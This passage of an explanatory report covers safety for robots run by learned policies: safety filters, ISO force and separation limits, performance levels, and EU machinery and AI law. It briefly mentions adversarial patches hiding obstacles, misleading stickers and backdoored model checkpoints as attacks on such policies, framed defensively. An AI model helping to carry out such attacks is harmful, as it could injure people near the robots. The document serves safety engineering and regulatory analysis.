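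Switching abruptly between policies can also prevent the robot from finishing. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) replaced the switch with a learned barrier function that changes each action as little as necessary. Safe completion of a similar bag-lifting task rose from 38% to 80%.

Conformal calibration can give a learned filter a statistical guarantee. The monitors in the previous section calibrate on successful runs, which limits false alarms. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) instead calibrates on unsafe actions, which limits how often the filter lets one through. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 recorded unsafe actions, which is feasible when the failure is spilled sweets in a simulator but not when it is an injury.

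The limit also applies to each unsafe action separately. If a policy proposes 20 unsafe actions during a run and the filter's mistakes are independent, a 5% limit allows a 64% chance that at least one gets through. The guarantee also assumes that the backup policy always recovers. The experiments tested simulated navigation, not manipulation with an arm.

A low limit can make such a filter block many safe actions. If the filter's network encodes a safe scene and a dangerous one in the same way, the filter can't block the dangerous action without also blocking the safe one. Mootz and colleagues compared three designs and found that the one with a separate image encoder trained only on safety labels blocked the fewest safe actions.

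Some guarantees in this field concern task performance rather than harm. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, May 2026) proposes an "execution guarantee" for policies that use camera images. Its filter keeps the arm where the policy's camera can see and recognise the goal, and the guarantee is that the policy will perform there as well as it can. On a physical arm, the filter raised one diffusion policy's success rate from about 60% to 86%. This is a useful gain in reliability, but the filter does not limit how hard the arm can hit someone. The guarantee also depends on the unproven assumption that a policy will reach a goal it recognises.

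### Which guarantees are hard?

A hard guarantee allows no exceptions while its assumptions hold. A statistical one allows a stated share of failures.

| Safety layer | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier-function filter | Hard | Distances and the model of the arm are accurate, and a safe command always exists |
| Path-consistent filter | Hard | The person's position and speed, and the arm's tracking errors, stay within known bounds |
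| Tightening limit during denoising | Hard, for the planned chunk only | The arm follows the chunk, and the limit is still up to date |
| Calibrated image filter | Statistical | New unsafe actions resemble the recorded ones, and the backup policy works |
| Guidance, or an uncalibrated image filter | None | |

The hard guarantees require a formula for the danger, based on geometry, energy or something else, and measurements of the quantities in it. The system may have no measurement of the position of a person's hand behind a cereal box. The barrier-function filter used by Huang and colleagues finds obstacles with a neural network that processes camera images, and it models only the robot's hand, as an ellipsoid. The filter cannot protect an object that the network misses or one that the robot's elbow hits. An adversarial patch might also hide an obstacle from that network, which is a good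 reason to give the filter different sensors from the policy.

The correct energy limit depends on which part of the body the robot could hit, and safety standards supply many of these limits. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) reports an analysis of collision energy for a robot deployed in a factory. In its slow zone, the robot's right arm reached at most 60% of the energy limit for a person's hand. The analysis did not include head collisions among the foreseeable ones. Staying within the limit for a head would require slowing the robot further, from 70% to about 43% of its normal speed.

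### Hazards that distance and energy limits miss

The robot needs a separate limit on force because a limit on kinetic energy does not restrict how hard a stationary arm pushes. The stiff controller in the earlier example would press on a wrist with 150 N while the arm had no kinetic energy.

Sharp tools change the limits. Römer and colleagues allowed 0.265 joules when the gripper might bump a hand that is free to move, 265 times the limit for the fork near an eye. A filter that does not register that the gripper has picked up a knife will apply the wrong limit.

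Heat is harder for a safety filter to handle because a hot pan can look exactly like a cold one. Mootz and colleagues prove that no filter can distinguish two situations that produce the same sensor readings, so a filter that uses only ordinary cameras must either let the robot hand over both pans or block both. A temperature sensor would let the filter tell them apart.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that spilled liquid is a serious danger in an older person's home but may matter less in a factory. A tilt limit would prevent some spills, but someone has to decide where it should apply.

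A robot that picks up bleach instead of water can pour it without exceeding any limit on distance, force or speed. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) separates the safety of physical contact from safety that depends on what objects are and what they are for. Neither ensures the other, since a robot can also carry out a sensible plan too roughly.

Some researchers are trying to let users specify such limits directly. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that takes a written rule. Both filters rely on learned networks to recognise when the limit applies, so they lack the hard guarantee that makes a simple braking filter attractive.

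## What do safety standards and laws require?

A safety filter needs a limit to enforce and a maximum acceptable failure rate. Standards bodies set both for factory robots long before learned policies came into use. Much of their approach also applies to learned policies, because it doesn't depend on the robot's program being correct.

### Bounding the program instead of trusting it

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The current edition (ISO, February 2025) has one part for robot manufacturers and another for integrators, the companies that install robots.

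The integrator starts with a risk assessment, which lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, such as crushing a hand against a fixture. It also estimates how severe and how likely each one is. The integrator then changes the design to reduce these risks, for example by using a rounder gripper or a slower arm. *Safety functions* deal with much of the remaining risk. One might cut power to the motors when somebody opens a gate, and another might cap the arm's speed. They work separately from the program that performs the task, so a bug in that program can't switch them off.

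This separation makes a learned policy usable in a factory. An integrator who puts a diffusion policy behind a fence has to show only that the fence holds and the arm stops when the gate opens, not that the policy never swings the arm wildly.

The new edition does tie the assessment to the task, though. IDEC, a maker of automation equipment, explains that an *application* now includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, and that only an application, not a robot arm alone, can count as "collaborative", or suitable for work alongside people. This is a problem for vision-language-action models because a user can switch a robot from folding towels to picking up scissors with a single sentence, even if the integrator only assessed it for folding towels.

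### Keeping away or touching gently

A robot that has to hand things to people can't be fenced off from them. For such robots, ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification whose content is now part of ISO 10218, describes the two approaches that Römer and colleagues used as their safety conditions.

*Speed and separation monitoring* stops the robot before a person can reach it. The distance it needs is roughly

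S = v_person · (T_react + T_stop) + v_robot · T_react + B + C

where T_react is the time the system takes to respond, T_stop is the time the arm takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor registers it. Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s, an arm moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds. With 15 cm for braking and 20 cm for C, the arm has to start stopping when the person is 1.09 m away. In a small kitchen, it would spend much of the day standing still.

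*Power and force limiting* allows contact but limits its force. ISO/TS 15066 sets the limits by body region, based on the onset of pain. A steady squeeze may reach 140 N on the hand but only 65 N on the face. A brief impact on the hand may reach twice the steady limit, but the specification lists no permitted impact force for the face. Separate pressure limits cover contact with edges and points. The stiff controller in the earlier example pushed with 150 N, which exceeds the steady limit for the hand.

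### Once in a million hours

Standards grade the reliability of a safety function in *performance levels*, from a to e. An industrial robot's main safety functions usually have to reach level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would prevent the function from working when needed, whether or not anyone is nearby.

Showing this by testing alone is impractical. By the zero-failure rule from the section on test runs, it would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years for one robot running day and night. Toyota's 1,800 physical rollouts, even at five minutes each, would total 150 hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots could complete the required hours in about four months, but the count would restart whenever the company retrained the policy.

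Hardware makers get there by calculation instead. Suppose a safety function has two independent channels, each of which fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the system stops the robot as soon as they disagree. Almost all single failures are then harmless. If 2% of failures hit both channels at once, because of a power surge for example, the pair fails dangerously at a rate of

0.02 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 5,000,000 hours

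which is good enough for level d. (This ignores the small chance of two unrelated failures at the same moment.)

Two copies of a neural network given the same image make the same mistake, so the 2% becomes 100% and the second channel adds nothing. Two differently trained networks would do better, but both may well miss a gloved hand if gloves were rare in their training data. Engineers would have to measure how often the networks fail together, which again requires a very large number of tests.

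### When the network has to see the person

The case for a learned policy is therefore strong as long as conventional safety functions limit what it can do. Those functions don't need to interpret the scene. For example, a laser scanner can stop the arm when anything comes within a metre, whether or not it is a hand.

In a kitchen, the safety function itself would have to tell a cup from the fingers next to it. A network that missed one hand in 1,000 would be impressive compared with the policies described so far. But if hands came near the gripper ten times an hour, it would fail dangerously once every 100 hours, 10,000 times more often than level d permits.

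The right force limit also depends on what the gripper is holding, so the system has to recognise a knife just as reliably. A mathematical proof like the one behind the filter by Römer and colleagues isn't enough, because level d applies to the whole chain, including the brakes and the sensor that locates the person.

### Standards for AI and for humanoids

Two technical reports address machine learning in safety functions, but they offer guidance rather than requirements, so they give a certifier little to check. IBF Solutions, a company that sells compliance software, describes ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, as the first basis for developing AI-based safety functions. ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) covers the implications of machine learning for risk assessment, and its content has gone into the draft of the next version of ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. ISO and its electrical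 counterpart, the IEC, have worked on a follow-up with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Even the basic assumption that a machine without power is safe does not hold for humanoid robots. If an emergency stop cuts power to a two-legged robot's motors, the robot falls over, possibly onto someone nearby. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

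### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires a risk assessment that includes foreseeable misuse. It also lists six higher-risk categories for which the manufacturer must use an outside assessor, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Two of these cover machine learning that ensures a safety function and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", whether sold separately or built into a machine.

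A network that detects people and stops the arm could fall into these categories, but a policy that folds towels does not, because it is not designed to reduce a risk.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Read literally, the term excludes a network whose parameters never change after training. The Danish Technological Institute, which certifies machinery, interprets it more broadly in *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, including any machine-learning system that generalises from data, even if all the training took place before the machine went into operation. Intertek, another certification company, also thinks that models with fixed parameters may qualify. The interpretation matters because almost every policy and person detector in use today has fixed parameters while it runs.

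Industry groups cited this uncertainty when they asked for a delay of at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that outside assessment was crucial to safety, and the groups dropped the request in early 2026. The official guide should eventually clarify the term, but in October 2026 its editors had yet to agree on the text about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Manufacturers may have to follow the rule before they have official guidance on what it means.

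The task policy still has to meet the regulation's general requirements. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. Nothing the machine holds may fall, which rules out a stop that opens the gripper. A lost network connection must not create a danger, which matters for policies that run on remote computers. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". A fence or a software limit can enforce the movement space, but a general-purpose robot's task is hard to define.

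The regulation may not apply to some robots at all. It exempts research machinery for temporary use in laboratories, which probably covers many of the arms in the studies described here. It also exempts household appliances that fall under the EU's electrical or radio equipment rules. Whether a towel-folding humanoid counts as a household appliance is a legal question that would decide which safety rules apply to it.

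### How the AI Act fits in

Most requirements of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a product is high-risk only if the AI is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo an outside assessment.

"Safety component" has a wider meaning here than in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission gives the example of AI that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency, which still counts as a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a policy that could break someone's wrist would also count. But it would usually fail the second condition, because an ordinary robot arm is not on the list of machines that need outside assessment.

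| | Policy that performs the task | Network that detects people and stops the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Automation | Safety |
| Outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation | Not on account of the policy | Yes, if "self-evolving" includes it |
| High-risk under the AI Act | Probably not | Probably, if it needs outside assessment |

In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and robustness. The Omnibus set the same date for high-risk AI in other products. The Machinery Regulation will apply for about 18 months without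 the new AI requirements. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on any that exist for the AI Act.

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, says that the Omnibus aims to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. *AI Omnibus deal*, from the campaign group EDRi, is more critical and treats the move as part of a rollback of safeguards. Either way, the table suggests that the largest gap predates the Omnibus. The policy that decides where the arm goes is probably not classed as high-risk with or without the Omnibus, and the law relies on other parts of the machine to contain it.

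### Duties on cybersecurity

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard. Connecting a remote device must not create a danger, and the machine must keep a record of any intervention in its software. An unauthenticated connection like the one in LeRobot would be hard to justify under these rules.

Requirements to log software interventions are less suited to attacks on the policy itself. A sticker placed on a parcel to mislead the policy changes no software, so there is no intervention to record. If the manufacturer installs a downloaded checkpoint that contains a backdoor, the log would show an authorised version. The general duty to withstand attacks might cover both if a court or regulator considers them foreseeable, and published research makes it increasingly difficult to argue that they aren't.

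In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity duties until December 2027. That is when the main obligations begin under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products in general. The manufacturers objected that the relevant standards would arrive too late and that they would have to comply twice. The Machinery Regulation's start date remains January 2027.

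### The United States

The United States has no close equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has traditionally had no regulation specific to robots and applies general rules on machine guarding and an employer's duty to provide a safe workplace. In practice, companies follow R15.06, the national version of ISO 10218. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reported that R15.06 was being updated based on the new edition of ISO 10218. These rules and standards protect workers, so they offer little protection to people who use robots at home.

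### What accident records can show

Accident data could in principle show whether learned policies injure people more often than scripted programs do. Under the Machinery Regulation, EU countries had to send the Commission their first data on accidents and serious near misses by July 2025, and must send more every five years. Sources for this data include Eurostat's workplace accident statistics, a database of injuries and the Safety Gate alerts about dangerous products. In the United States, employers must report deaths, amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA.

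None of these sources appears to separate injuries by type of controller. The European data are grouped by category of machinery, and the only categories that mention machine learning concern safety functions, so an injury caused by a learned task policy would not be listed separately. An American report might include the fact that a robot was involved but not whether a neural network or a script was controlling it. There are also no matching figures for hours of operation, so even a complete list of injuries would not give a rate.

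The new record-keeping rules will only partly help identify which types of controller are involved in serious incidents. From January 2027, a machine with self-evolving behaviour must be able to record how its safety software makes decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. But the requirement covers the safety system rather than the task policy, and the data are kept only to prove compliance when an authority asks. The requirements due by 2028 must also reflect the AI Act's article on reporting serious incidents. If the Commission asks for the type of controller in those reports, they could become the first official source of this information, at least for high-risk machines.
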